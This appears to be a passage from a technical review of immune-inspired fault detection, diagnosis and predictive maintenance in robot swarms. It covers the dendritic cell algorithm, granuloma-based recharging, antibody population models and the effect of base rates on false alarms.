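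Oates and colleagues tried five middle values for the migration threshold, from 15 to 240, and ran each three times for ten minutes. They flagged places with scores above 0.6 and compared the results with a calculated ideal. A threshold of 30 worked best overall. The highest error rate was a false positive rate of 0.16, at a threshold of 240, where cells sampled for so long that they often mixed samples from safe and dangerous places. Errors rose during the runs, at least partly because the robot estimated its position from its wheels and gradually lost track of where it was.

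The experiment showed that the algorithm can run on a real robot's own computer with little tuning. It provides little evidence about detecting faulty robots, for two reasons. The robot was looking for pink cylinders, a problem that Oates and colleagues call trivial, and they did not compare the algorithm with any other classifier. Mokhtar and colleagues came closer to fault detection in 2009 with a version for on-line error detection in modular robots, which are built from units that can join and separate.

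The nearest precedent for robots judging one another comes from sensor networks. Greensmith and colleagues describe how Jungwon Kim and others used packet-sending patterns as signals to identify nodes that might be under attack, and call the results satisfactory.

### The linear classifier objection

In the example, a cell labels its suspects with a 1 when 2P + D is greater than 4S, using the totals over its sampling time. This rule is a linear classifier because it compares a weighted sum with a fixed limit. Every cell uses the same weights, so a different migration threshold changes how long a cell samples but not how it weighs the signals. In *Geometrical Insights into the Dendritic Cell Algorithm*, Stibor, Oates and colleagues (2009) proved that the algorithm's signal processing amounts to a collection of linear classifiers with parallel boundaries, and concluded that the algorithm is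 of very limited use on more complex problems.

Suppose foraging robots normally drive fast when empty and slowly when loaded. A slow empty robot and a fast loaded robot are then both suspicious, but no weighted sum of speed and load separates these two cases from the two normal ones. A designer can use the mismatch between speed and load as the danger signal instead, but has then done the difficult part of the classification by hand.

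The algorithm's developers, including Greensmith, Aickelin and Oates, accepted the criticism in *Quiet in Class* (Gu, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2013) but replied that it affects only one part of the algorithm. The cells also smooth the signals over time, sample over different periods and link trouble to suspects. Gu and colleagues tested the smoothing on 100 artificial datasets in which two noisy classes alternated in long blocks and overlapped to different degrees.

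The dendritic cell algorithm made fewer errors than a trained linear classifier that judged each moment separately, but more than the same classifier with its decisions added up over a window of time. A fixed-length window also worked better than one that varied with signal strength, as a dendritic cell's does. Gu and colleagues warned that replacing the weak parts with standard ones might "eradicate" the algorithm.

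The test data contained no suspects, so the test did not cover linking trouble to a culprit. That link is the most interesting part for a swarm, because robots need to know which neighbour to act on, and a classifier that only detects trouble does not identify one. Robots may not need artificial cells for this. A robot could use any good trouble detector and count how often each neighbour was present when it fired. Comparing the algorithm with that simple count would be the natural next experiment.

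### Who chooses the danger signals

The algorithm needs no recording of normal behaviour and no majority of healthy neighbours. But it does need expert knowledge in advance, as Gu, Greensmith and colleagues (2009) note in *PCA 4 DCA*, because someone must decide which measurements indicate danger and which indicate safety.

In computer security, Greensmith and colleagues chose signals to fit the attack they expected. A port scan, in which an intruder probes a machine for openings, sends many small packets of similar size, so the researchers used a high packet rate as the danger signal and a large average packet size as the safe signal. Greensmith, Aickelin and Twycross (2006), in *Articulation and Clarification of the Dendritic Cell Algorithm*, tested several assignments of signals on port scans because the choice affects how the algorithm behaves. An intruder who used large packets would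 produce the safe signal, which suppresses the alarm.

In *Towards the development of robot immune system*, Akram and Raza (2018) simulated a single robot that looked after its own health, using its energy consumption, battery level, and motor and controller temperatures as signals. These are sensible signs of mechanical trouble, but a hijacked robot that deliberately misleads other robots can have cool motors and a full battery.

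For rogue robots, the better signals are probably signs of harm to the swarm, such as collisions, blocked paths or missing deliveries. These signs can be ambiguous, because deliveries also fall when a resource runs out and robots bump into one another in any narrow passage. *A Review on Immune-Inspired Node Fault Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* points out that danger theory replaces the problem of telling self from non-self with that of telling danger from its absence. Detecting danger is easier when a swarm has one clear goal and its robots can measure progress towards it, and harder when the harm appears long after the act that caused it.

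### Surrounding a failing robot

Another part of the immune response contains damage after an alarm. Macrophages are cells that engulf microbes, but some microbes survive and multiply inside them. An infected macrophage releases chemokines, molecules that attract other immune cells. These cells gather around it and wall it off from healthy tissue, forming a granuloma, as happens in tuberculosis.

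Ismail (2011) simulated granuloma formation in *Immune-Inspired Self-Healing Swarm Robotic Systems* and derived a rule for robots from it. Bjerknes, Ismail and colleagues (2015), in *An artificial immune system for self-healing in swarm robotic systems*, and later Timmis and colleagues, applied the rule to the case where a robot anchors the swarm because it has too little charge to drive but enough to keep its lights on.

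The failing robot works out how much energy it needs and broadcasts the amount to robots within a set radius. Healthy robots that receive the call exchange their positions and energy levels, and the nearest one comes alongside to share its charge. If that robot cannot spare enough, the failing robot keeps calling and more robots come. In the design for real robots, the helpers and the failing robot show green lights so that all the others treat the group as an obstacle and continue towards the beacon.

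Timmis and colleagues compared this rule with three others in a simulated swarm of ten robots. Each robot began with 5,000 joules, and after 100 seconds the researchers cut between one and five of them to 500 joules, the minimum needed to move. Under the first alternative, no robot recharged the failing ones. Under the second, the nearest robot donated up to 1,500 joules, and under the third, three robots shared the donation. The researchers ran each case ten times, for 1,000 simulated seconds per run. The table gives the approximate time at which the robots' average distance from the beacon fell below 5 centimetres.

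| Failing robots | No recharging | One donor | Three donors | Granuloma rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 s | 650 s | 650 s | 650 s |
| 2 | 850 s | 900 s | 800 s | 800 s |
| 3 | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | 850 s |
| 4 or 5 | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | 950–1,000 s |

With one or two failures, the choice of rule made little difference to how long the swarm took to reach the beacon, although a swarm without recharging left its failed robots behind. With three or more failures, only the granuloma rule got the swarm to the beacon. Single donors gave away so much energy that they risked failing too, and groups of three donors got in one another's way on the way to the failed robots.

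Some of the statistics in the paper are unreliable. For example, Timmis and colleagues call three donors significantly better than one when three or more robots fail, but none of their p-values (0.43, 0.09 and 0.88) is significant. The main result does not depend on those comparisons. A larger gap is that the trials do not show why the granuloma rule performed best. The rule both lets the number of helpers vary and has the other robots keep going, and Timmis and colleagues did not test these two features separately. They had not yet tried the rule on physical robots.

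The rule also repairs only one fault, loss of power. Recharging a robot with a broken motor will not make it move, although surrounding it might still stop it from anchoring the others.

### When the failing robot is hostile

Under the granuloma rule, a failing robot diagnoses itself and calls for help, and the others respond without checking for the fault themselves. As with other self-checks, a frozen robot cannot make the call and a rogue robot has no reason to, so neither would be contained.

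A hijacked robot could also call for help when nothing is wrong. Because it reports its own energy needs, it could exaggerate them to summon more helpers and drain their energy. If a swarm of ten needs five robots to move, as the e-pucks did, a hostile robot that kept five others busy would leave only four free to travel, and the swarm would stop. This would anchor the swarm more thoroughly than a dead motor does. A less conspicuous attack would be to show the green light, which can make the other robots ignore the hijacked one.

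The biological process has a similar weakness. Timmis and colleagues note that microbes can use the macrophages that swallow them as a "taxi" to spread through the body. Drawing healthy robots close to a hijacked one could be just as risky if they exchange data as well as energy when they dock.

Helpers could take simple precautions, such as checking that the caller is motionless, limiting how much energy any robot may receive, and refusing a second call that comes too soon after the first. These would make false calls less rewarding, but they would not contain a rogue robot that never calls for help. To contain such a robot, its neighbours would have to start the response themselves, based on evidence the suspect does not control, and surround the robot without recharging it.

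## Memory of past faults: antibody populations and diagnosis

The granuloma rule has only one repair, recharging. If motors, sensors and software can all fail, a swarm has to diagnose a robot's fault before choosing a repair, and it can do this faster if it remembers the faults it has already resolved.

### Antibodies that recognise one another

Immune memory is usually explained by immune cells that survive after an infection, but in 1974 the immunologist Niels Jerne proposed a further mechanism. An antibody binds its target with a part called the paratope. Jerne suggested that antibodies also carry features called idiotopes, which the paratopes of other antibodies can bind. An antibody becomes more common when it binds something and rarer when other antibodies bind it. Antibodies would therefore regulate one another even when no germ is present, and these interactions could preserve a trace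 of past infections.

Farmer, Packard and Perelson (1986), in *The Immune System, Adaptation, and Machine Learning*, turned Jerne's idea into a model simple enough to simulate on a computer. Whitbrook, Aickelin and Garibaldi (2008), in *Idiotypic Immune Networks in Mobile Robot Control*, set out its equation term by term. If Cᵢ is the concentration of antibody i and Aⱼ that of antigen j, then

dCᵢ/dt = b · [Σ Uᵢⱼ · Cᵢ · Aⱼ − k₁ · Σ Vᵢₘ · Cᵢ · Cₘ + Σ Wᵢₚ · Cᵢ · Cₚ] − k₂ · Cᵢ.

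The first sum is the growth from binding antigens. The second is the loss when other antibodies bind antibody i, and the third is the growth when antibody i binds them. U, V and W measure how well each pair fits together, and the product of two concentrations reflects how often the pair meets. The constant b sets the overall rate, k₁ the strength of suppression relative to stimulation, and k₂ the death rate.

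The biology behind the model is doubtful. Greensmith, Whitbrook and Aickelin (2010), in *Artificial Immune Systems*, state that no physical evidence supports the network theory. An algorithm can still work if the biology that inspired it is wrong, but then the success of the real immune system is not evidence that the algorithm will work.

Roboticists first used the equation mainly to choose a single robot's next action, treating situations as antigens and possible actions as antibodies. Whitbrook and colleagues complained that none of these studies had compared the network with a controller that lacked it.

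### Comparing a new fault with faults already resolved

The diagnosis system that O'Keeffe and colleagues built in 2018 borrows the idea of immune memory but not Farmer's equation. To detect faults, a robot and its neighbour each describe the robot's behaviour in six bits:

- whether any robot is within about a metre
- whether any robot is within about 30 cm
- whether the robot is moving at more than 80% of its top speed
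- whether it is moving at more than 20% of its top speed
- whether it is turning at more than 40% of its fastest rate
- whether its software has hung

If the descriptions disagree in at least 26 of 29 successive observations, which take about three seconds, the neighbour declares a fault. The two sets of descriptions from that period become the fault's signature.

When a fault is new to the swarm, the neighbour drives up to the suspect, warns other robots away and runs six tests in a fixed order.

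1. Software hang: the suspect ignores an instruction to stop and keeps moving.
2. Power failure: the suspect does not respond and is motionless.
3. Complete sensor failure: the suspect cannot detect the robot beside it.
4. Complete motor failure: the suspect cannot spin on each wheel in turn.
5. Partial motor failure: the suspect curves when told to drive straight.
6. Partial sensor failure: the suspect loses track of its neighbour while turning a full circle.

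Tests for the most disabling faults come first because those faults would distort the later tests. A robot without power, for example, would also fail the motor test. The first failed test determines the repair, which is a restart with fresh power, new sensors or new motors. If the descriptions then agree again, the neighbour stores the signature with its diagnosis and shares it with the swarm. A robot that passes every test counts as a false alarm and goes back to work.

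For later faults, the robots first compare the new signature with up to 18 stored ones. They measure similarity with the Pearson correlation,

r = Σ(F − F̄)(G − Ḡ) / √(Σ(F − F̄)² · Σ(G − Ḡ)²),

where F and G stand for corresponding bits of the two signatures, and F̄ and Ḡ for their averages. Identical signatures give r = 1, and unrelated ones give values near 0. If the best match exceeds 0.56, the robots skip the tests and try the repair that worked before.

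O'Keeffe and colleagues tested the system on simulated marXbots, wheeled robots 17 cm across, in one-hour runs. The swarm switched between tasks at random, and up to half the robots could be faulty at once. Swarms of 10 robots diagnosed 68% of faults from memory, and swarms of 40 to 160 diagnosed 74–76%. Between 3% and 5% of attempts to diagnose from memory failed.

The 68% is better than it looks, because the highest share a swarm could reach was about 80%. A swarm of ten typically met about 30 faults in an hour, and it had to test each of the six kinds at least once before it could remember that kind. When O'Keeffe and colleagues gave a swarm the memory that another had gathered in a different arena, the share rose to 93%, which is good evidence that the memory itself was useful.

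They also repeated the beacon task from the anchoring experiments with one to five faulty robots out of ten. Diagnosis and repair greatly improved the swarm's progress in most cases, sometimes making it faster than a healthy swarm. The extra speed was partly a side effect of testing, because two robots busy with a test repel the others, which then travel as a smaller and faster group.

The repairs were simulated too, since no existing swarm robot could replace another's motor in the field. Each robot had only one fault at a time, and one of the six bits directly indicated a software hang, which made that fault easy to recognise. O'Keeffe (2019), in *Immune-Inspired Fault Diagnosis for Robot Swarms*, also tested the approach on physical robots and found that it improved the swarm's tolerance of the faults examined.

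### Why gradual wear is harder to detect

In most of the tests so far, a part broke suddenly in a few robots while the rest worked normally. Real robots often fail because dust and debris build up on their motors and sensors. Lau and colleagues had included a gradual slowdown in one robot, but *Detecting and diagnosing faults in autonomous robot swarms with an artificial antibody population model* (O'Keeffe, 2025) covers swarms in which every robot wears out at its own rate.

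Wear undermines the assumption that most robots are healthy. Even before worn robots become the majority, each one that escapes detection makes the swarm a poorer standard of comparison, so the next is harder to detect. There is also no sharp line between healthy and faulty robots, so someone has to decide how much wear counts as a fault.

O'Keeffe gave each motor a condition d, which falls from 1 (perfect) to 0 (useless). A wheel's top speed, apart from random noise, is

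v = v_max / (1 + e^(−5(2d − 1))).

In trials with ten foraging robots, the swarm collected most when robots went for maintenance at a condition of 0.7 to 0.8, so O'Keeffe set the target at 0.75. At 0.75, the formula gives a wheel 92% of its maximum speed, slightly less than the 99% it has when new. The wheel drops to half its maximum speed at 0.5 and to 12% at 0.3, where some robots could no longer get back to base. Power use gives an earlier warning, rising in O'Keeffe's model from 75% of the motor's maximum when new to about 97% at a condition of 0.75.

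### The antibody population model

Each robot measures its speed, rate of turning and power use six times a second, and scales each measurement to a range from 0 to 1. Every five seconds it completes a new record with 30 readings of each. It stores the record as an artificial antibody with a population of zero, unless it already holds a similar one. It also keeps its last 50 seconds of behaviour and compares its records with the equivalent data from its neighbours.

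Sensor wear needs a different measurement, because a robot cannot tell from its own readings how far its signal reaches. The robot looks for neighbours it can detect but that cannot detect it, and records the distance to the nearest one. If there is none, it records the maximum range of four metres.

To compare two records, the robot lines them up and adds up the differences between their readings. If the total is D, the match is s − D, or zero if D exceeds the limit s. The overall match m is an average over the different measurements and alignments, and over the record run forwards and backwards. When the robot compares a motor record with recent behaviour, s is 4, so the 30 readings may differ by at most 0.13 on average. Comparison with known faults is stricter, with s = 1.5 and an average difference of at most 0.05. (The published formula adds signed differences, which could cancel out.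 O'Keeffe presumably means their absolute sizes.)

The population xᵢ of a record pᵢ then changes according to

dxᵢ/dt = m(pᵢ, W_self) · [1 + k₁ · max m(pᵢ, Y)] − k₂ · Σ m(pᵢ, Wⱼ) − k₃.

- **m(pᵢ, W_self)** is the match with the robot's own last 50 seconds. Behaviour that the robot keeps repeating makes the population grow.
- **1 + k₁ · max m(pᵢ, Y)** is the effect of memory. Y is a shared store of records labelled as faulty, and the closest match in it speeds up growth. A resemblance to a known fault has no effect unless the robot is currently behaving that way.
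- **k₂ · Σ m(pᵢ, Wⱼ)** is suppression by the neighbours. The sum runs over the other robots, and behaviour that they share shrinks the population.
- **k₃** is a constant rate of decline, which removes records that nothing sustains.

The robot repeats the calculation every 50 seconds. It deletes a record if its population falls below 0 and declares a fault if a population rises above 1. Robots report their own speed and power, so a hijacked robot could report false figures.

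The following example uses invented matches for a swarm of ten robots and O'Keeffe's constants for motors (k₁ = 0.24, k₂ = 0.3, k₃ = 1.2). It treats each calculation as one step.

| Robot | Match with itself | Match with a known fault | Total match with nine neighbours | Change per step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2.0 | 0 | 9.0 | −1.90 | Record deleted |
| Worn, unfamiliar fault | 2.0 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.53 | Fault after 2 steps |
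| Worn, familiar fault | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | +1.01 | Fault after 1 step |
| Worn like one neighbour, unfamiliar fault | 2.0 | 0 | 2.8 | −0.04 | Record deleted |
| Worn like one neighbour, familiar fault | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | +0.44 | Fault after 3 steps |

Without memory, a single neighbour with the same wear can hide a robot's fault, as in the crossregulation model. Memory can overcome this if it already includes a record of the fault. It is unclear how strongly it does so in practice, because *Anticipating Degradation*, O'Keeffe's 2025 companion paper, gives the same three constants but applies them to different terms.

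O'Keeffe's model keeps little of Farmer's 1986 network, in which antibodies act on one another and their growth depends on how common they already are. It compares each record with streams of behaviour, and the record's population serves as a running score. O'Keeffe describes the version without memory as an outlier detector comparable to the crossregulation model and Carminati's classifiers. A plain outlier score with a list of known faults might work as well, but O'Keeffe did not test one.

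### Detecting wear in one robot

O'Keeffe simulated TurtleBot3 robots, small two-wheeled research machines, collecting resources in a 10 m by 10 m arena. In the first tests, one of the ten robots wore out while the other nine stayed at fixed conditions above 0.75. O'Keeffe ran each setting ten times.

O'Keeffe compared three versions of the model: one without memory, a first-order version that remembered the faults flagged by the version without memory, and a second-order version that remembered those flagged by the first-order version. The table gives the median share of time during which the model flagged the worn robot while its condition was at or below 0.75. The figures in brackets are the robot's median condition when first detected, ideally 0.75.

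| Worn part; condition of the other robots | No memory | First-order memory | Second-order memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors; 0.75–1 | 0.67 (0.45) | 0.85 (0.57) | 0.85 (0.57) |
| Motors; 0.85–1 | 0.78 (0.53) | 0.86 (0.60) | 0.86 (0.60) |
| Motors; 0.95–1 | 0.64 (0.40) | 0.79 (0.54) | 0.82 (0.57) |
| Sensor; 0.75–1 | 0.85 (0.54) | 0.85 (0.59) | 0.97 (0.69) |
| Sensor; 0.85–1 | 0.80 (0.53) | 0.86 (0.55) | 0.93 (0.64) |
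| Sensor; 0.95–1 | 0.79 (0.61) | 0.84 (0.63) | 1.00 (0.74) |

The median false positive rate was zero throughout. Memory improved the detection of motor wear from 0.64–0.78 to 0.79–0.86, but detection still came later than O'Keeffe wanted. At a condition of 0.57, a wheel has lost about a third of its speed. One likely reason for the late detection is that speed and turning together count twice as much as power use, although power use is the best early sign. O'Keeffe suggests giving power use more weight.

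Some of the gain in this test may come from judging runs with a memory that already held their own records. O'Keeffe excluded those records while tuning the model but does not report doing so here. Detection still came earlier when later tests applied the stored memory to new runs, so the benefit is probably real. The memory stayed fixed during each run, so the tests show only that a swarm can use a stored memory. The 2018 system also built up its memory as it worked.

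O'Keeffe chose the constants by hand because automatic tuning could not handle having no clear boundary between healthy and worn robots. Under the strict definition, flagging a robot at 0.76 is a false positive and flagging it at 0.6 is a success, even though 0.76 is closer to the ideal.

### When memory causes false alarms

The second-order sensor has the best figures in the table, but they are misleading because they measure shares of time, which its usually brief false detections hardly affected. When O'Keeffe counted separate detections instead, this version made about as many false detections as true ones, or more, at every swarm size.

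The memory caused this. A sensor record contains only one measurement, so the known faults lie along a single scale of wear. Each time the model detects milder wear and stores it, the range of readings that resemble a fault moves closer to normal. Motor records have three measurements, and a healthy robot is less likely to resemble a fault in all three. The memory also had more influence on sensors. With O'Keeffe's constants, it can raise growth by at most 59% for sensors, compared with 36% for motors.

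This resembles autoimmunity, and it happens because the system learns from its own unchecked decisions. O'Keeffe proposes adding either another measurement, such as signal strength, or a memory of normal behaviour to offset the memory of faults.

### How many robots, and how many worn ones

The model needs about five robots to work reliably. In smaller swarms, too few neighbours suppress normal behaviour and false positives are common. Adding robots beyond five made little difference, which suggests that a robot in a large swarm could compare itself with only a few others.

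O'Keeffe then let between one and ten robots in a swarm of ten wear out at the same time, and restored each to its starting condition as soon as the model flagged it. False detections of motor faults were rare with up to five robots wearing out. With six or more, false detections increased, especially in the versions with memory, and true detections fell slightly. Worn robots that behaved alike suppressed one another's records, and the remaining healthy robots became the outliers. The model therefore still depended on a healthy majority, even with memory.

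Sudden partial damage was harder to detect than gradual wear because it didn't become more obvious over time. When O'Keeffe cut the motor condition of some robots by a third, the model detected many of the faults if only a few robots were affected, but tolerated most of them if a majority were. It almost never detected the same loss in sensors. Tolerating a fault that most robots share is useful when rough ground has slowed every robot, but harmful when the robots are breaking down together.

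Complete failures were easier to detect. Even without memory, the model detected dead motors throughout every run, whatever the size of the swarm. It needed ten robots to detect a dead sensor consistently, because in smaller swarms the faulty robot was out of range of the others much of the time.

O'Keeffe informally compares these results with those of earlier detectors. In swarms of ten, the model without memory gets an F-score of 1 for complete motor and sensor failures. In Carminati and colleagues' tests, the learned classifiers also scored 1 for dead motors, and the crossregulation model scored 0.80–0.85. All three of those detectors scored 0.4–0.7 for sensor failure.

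The motor comparison is suggestive, although the robots, tasks and swarm sizes differed. The sensor comparison is much weaker because the faults were different. Carminati and colleagues disabled the proximity sensors, which their detectors did not measure directly. O'Keeffe disabled the signal that other robots use to locate the faulty one, and the model measures that signal directly.

### Diagnosis and foraging

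The model distinguishes motor faults from sensor faults automatically because it stores their records separately. To identify which motor is worn, it finds the closest match among the known faults, which O'Keeffe had labelled left, right or both. In practice, a technician or diagnostic tests would supply these labels during repairs.

The diagnosis was right in 79% of attempts and wrong in 12%. In the other 9%, the robot had no fault to diagnose. If those attempts are excluded, 87% of diagnoses were right. But both motors were worn in 75% of all detections, so always diagnosing wear in both motors would have been right about three quarters of the time. The model does better than that, but its advantage is smaller than it appears from the 87% alone.

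In the final tests, all the robots wore out as they foraged for 15 minutes. A robot that detected a fault in itself drove back to base for maintenance. In one version of the task, robots always knew their own position. In the other, they had to stay linked to the base by a chain of robots within range of one another. Some arenas were open, and others had three narrow corridors between the base and the resources.

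Swarms of 10 and 20 robots collected 70–97% as much as they would have with perfect detection at the best moment. In the abstract, O'Keeffe describes this as a percentage of performance "in perfect conditions", but the robots in the benchmark were wearing out too. The lowest figure came from 20 robots in the open arena and the highest from 10 in the corridors, and in both cases the robots knew their position.

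A few robots in the chain task ran out of power away from the base, but no robot that knew its position did. These robots often had to stand still, which hid the wear on their motors, and a break in the chain could prevent a robot from returning even after the model had detected its fault. O'Keeffe's simulation was harsh in this respect because motors wore out at the same rate whether or not they were running.

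### Acting before a robot fails

Sending a worn robot home while it can still drive is a form of predictive maintenance, which industry uses to service machines before they break. It goes against the traditional view that a swarm can lose individual robots and still do its job.

O'Keeffe and Millard (2023), in *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms*, built the first such system for swarms. Five simulated robots dug a tunnel, and a robot went back for maintenance when its typical power use over five seconds of readings exceeded a fixed limit. A similar check covered its signal range. Over ten runs, nine robots ran out of power without maintenance, and none did with the system on. However, the maintained swarm used almost twice as much energy as one without wear, partly because worn motors draw more power before they slow down. The system also detected worn digging tools late,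 because robots recorded the tools' power use only while digging, which they spent little time doing.

*Anticipating Degradation* compared this approach with the usual alternative of shutting a faulty robot down where it stands and sending out a replacement. The table shows how much more or less the swarm collected when the antibody model sent worn robots home. The first figure in each cell is relative to shutting robots down when the same model flagged them, and the second is relative to shutting them down at the best moment with perfect detection.

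| Robots | Open arena, position known | Open arena, chain | Corridors, position known | Corridors, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +64%, −6% | −60%, −78% | +76%, −16% | No figure |
| 10 | +110%, −3% | +109%, −1% | +65%, −1% | +950%, +50% |
| 20 | +137%, +6% | +209%, +3% | +96%, +20% | +100%, +16% |

The first figures exaggerate the advantage of predictive maintenance because O'Keeffe had tuned the model to detect wear early. Early detection suits a robot that has to drive home, whereas shutting robots down works better if the swarm waits longer. The second figures are more informative. Predictive maintenance with an imperfect detector roughly matched or beat an ideal version of shutdown in most cases, and it kept the robots for reuse.

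Shutting robots down worked badly because each stopped robot became an obstacle. Working robots spent longer near it as they drove around it, so they were more likely to fail there too and enlarge the obstruction. In the corridors, a few stopped robots could block the way completely.

The clear exception was the swarm of five that relied on a chain in the open arena. Five robots were too few to cover the distance and tended to get stuck at the limit of their range. A replacement sent from the base could use the chain the stranded robots still formed and collect resources for a while before it got stuck too. O'Keeffe concludes that where robots depend on one another's positions, a worn robot also needs to plan its route home.

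## False alarms and the cost of acting on them

A false alarm wastes a trip if the swarm sends suspect robots back to base for maintenance, and loses the swarm a working robot if it shuts them down. If faults are rare enough, most flagged robots are healthy even when the detector's false positive rate is very low.

### When faults are rare

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explained the problem for programs that look for intruders on computer networks. Suppose a medical test is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of overlooking how rare the disease is.

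Axelsson imagined a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught both and wrongly flagged one innocent event in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, which still seems low, about 98% of its alarms would be false.

The same calculation works for robots. Let p be the share of robots that are faulty, d the share of time for which the detector flags a faulty robot, and f the share of time for which it flags a healthy one. Then

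precision = p · d / [p · d + (1 − p) · f].

The crossregulation detector had a detection rate d of 0.89 for the faults it detected best, and a false-alarm rate f of about 0.02. With one faulty robot in a swarm of 20, the swarm flags on average 0.89 faulty robots and 19 × 0.02 = 0.38 healthy ones at any moment, so precision is 0.89/1.27, or about 70%. With one faulty robot in 1,000, it flags on average 0.89 faulty robots and about 20 healthy ones, and precision drops to about 4%.

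| Faulty robots | f = 0.01 | f = 0.02 | f = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 82% | 70% | 61% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 31% | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 4% | 3% |

The bottom row can apply to small swarms too. A swarm of 20 in which one robot is faulty for 2% of the working time has the same base rate as a swarm of 1,000 in which one robot is always faulty. To keep precision at 70% with faults this rare, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.0004, a fiftieth of its actual rate.

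These percentages assume that a healthy robot is equally likely to be flagged in a swarm of any size, whether or not another robot is faulty. The 0.02 comes from runs in which no robot was faulty. A faulty robot could raise it, for instance by holding its neighbours back until they look unusual too. In the runs with a fault, Tarapore and colleagues measured how long the swarm flagged the faulty robot, but not how often it flagged the others.

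A test with frequent faults can make a detector look much more precise than it would be in use. In a test of the antibody model in O'Keeffe's *Detecting and diagnosing faults in autonomous robot swarms* (2025), only 2% of detections were false. But one robot in ten was always wearing out, typically going from nearly new to faulty in about four minutes. If wear were a hundred times slower and false detections continued at the same rate, there would be about two false detections for every true one. The ratio might be somewhat better, because some of the false detections were probably early detections of real wear, which would also become rarer.

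All these robot figures come from simulation, and none of the studies measured false alarms in swarms working outside a laboratory. Axelsson's comments on a large test of intrusion detectors suggest why this matters. The detectors did much worse on new kinds of attack, but their false alarm rates did not rise. Axelsson suspected this was because the attacks had changed between training and testing while the normal traffic had not. Tests on simulated swarms have a similar weakness if engineers tune and test a detector in the same arena with the same sensor noise.

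### What a longer decision window buys

When Tarapore and colleagues lengthened the crossregulation detector's nine-second window, which holds 90 verdicts, false positives always fell and detection always took longer.

If errors in different cycles were independent, taking a majority over more cycles would greatly reduce false alarms. If a robot wrongly judged a healthy neighbour abnormal in 30% of cycles, a majority of ten verdicts would be wrong 4.7% of the time, but a majority of 90 only about one time in 44,000. For a majority of 90 to be wrong at the observed rate of 2%, single verdicts would have to be wrong about 40% of the time, even without the neighbours' vote, which would reduce errors further.

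The errors are not independent because successive verdicts rely on nearly the same observations. Three of the six features describe the neighbour's last ten seconds of behaviour. Cycles are a tenth of a second apart, so consecutive cycles share 99% of that period, and even the first and last of the 90 cycles share about 11%. For these features, the 90 verdicts together cover about 19 seconds of behaviour, less than two separate ten-second periods. The three turning features overlap more, since the observer calculates them from everything it has seen of the neighbour.

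The neighbours' vote can correct one robot's noisy measurement, but if a healthy robot really is doing something unusual, all its neighbours see the same thing and make the same mistake.

A longer window reduces false alarms once it is long compared with the unusual behaviour. Some robots that joined the flock late had wandered for up to 120 seconds. For a majority decision over the window to tolerate them, the window would have to last at least 240 seconds, and a robot whose motors failed suddenly would then go unflagged for about two minutes.

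In computer security, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* also proposes waiting before responding to an alarm. It argues that acting on every alarm is expensive when intruders are rare, but that ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. How long a swarm can wait depends on how much harm a faulty robot does in the meantime. Tarapore and colleagues leave open whether a swarm could estimate that harm as it works and adjust its waiting time.

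### Counting time or counting flags

A false positive rate of 2% can mean very different numbers of false flags, depending on how long each flag lasts. In one hour, 20 healthy robots accumulate 72,000 robot-seconds, of which 2% is 1,440. That amounts to 144 false flags if each lasts for one ten-second detection cycle, or 12 if each lasts two minutes.

Which of two detectors ranks higher can depend on whether false alarms are measured by duration or by number. Suppose that in a swarm of 20 robots, one detector wrongly flags robots 2% of the time, in two-minute stretches, and another does so 1% of the time, in ten-second stretches. The second wrongly flags robots for half as much time but raises six times as many false alarms, 72 an hour instead of 12.

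Whether false alarms are better measured by duration or by number depends on how the swarm responds to them. If the other robots only ignore a robot while it is flagged, the harm grows with the time it spends wrongly flagged. If every flag sends a robot back to base, the harm grows with the number of false alarms, and a ten-second mistake does as much harm as a two-minute one. The antibody model's most sensitive version for sensor faults performed well when its false alarms were measured by duration but poorly when they were counted.

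O'Keeffe notes that, in this version, true detections were more likely than false ones to persist from one calculation to the next. Acting only on flags that persist for two calculations would probably remove many of the false ones, but it would add another 50 seconds' delay.

Axelsson recommends comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real intrusions expected, rather than with the number of false alarms that could occur. In the anchoring model, each robot has a mean time before failure of eight hours, so a swarm of 20 has about 2.5 faults an hour. At that rate, 12 false flags an hour would mean about five for every real fault, and 144 an hour would mean nearly 60.

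### Healthy robots that really are unusual

Flagging the robots that joined the flock late was correct if a flag means that a robot is behaving differently from its neighbours, but a false alarm if it means that the robot is broken.

A flag on a robot that has not found the flock is best judged by what the swarm does next. The robot contributes nothing to flocking, so the flag would be useful if it triggered a signal giving the others' location. It would be a false alarm if it led to shutdown, because that would turn a delay of a minute or two into a permanent loss.

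This also means a false positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing the intended response. O'Keeffe ran into this problem when tuning the antibody model. A momentary flag on a nearly new robot should count for less than a lasting one, but how much less depends on the cost of operating and repairing a robot and the value of its work, which vary by application.

### What each response costs

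The least disruptive response to a suspected fault is to keep watching. If the robot really is faulty, waiting does little harm in open space but can ruin the task where robots depend on one another or can block the way. *Anticipating Degradation* tested this by leaving faulty robots alone. In an open arena where robots knew their position, healthy members of a swarm of ten collected a median of 10 resources each when no robot had a fault, and 11 when 60% of the swarm had failing motors. In corridors where the robots had to form a chain back to base, motor faults in just 20% of the swarm reduced the healthy robots' median from 4 to 0.

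#### Shutting a suspect down

The anchoring experiments allow a rough estimate of when shutdown is worthwhile. Shutting down a robot with dead motors should cut the swarm's mean time to get clear from 879 seconds to 387, a saving of 492. Shutting down a healthy robot by mistake puts a dead one in the way, which raises the time from the baseline of 328 seconds to 387, a cost of 59. If P is the detector's precision, shutdown saves time on average when

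492 · P > 59 · (1 − P),

which means when P is above about 11%. At the 70% precision calculated for one faulty robot in 20, each shutdown would save an average of 327 seconds. At the 4% calculated for one in 1,000, each would waste 37.

The true threshold is probably higher than 11%. The estimate assumes that every correct flag concerns dead motors, the most harmful fault, and it leaves out the work a healthy robot would have done later. Repeated mistakes would also be worse than single ones because they could leave the swarm with too few robots to move. The 59-second figure is also uncertain because the times varied widely between runs.

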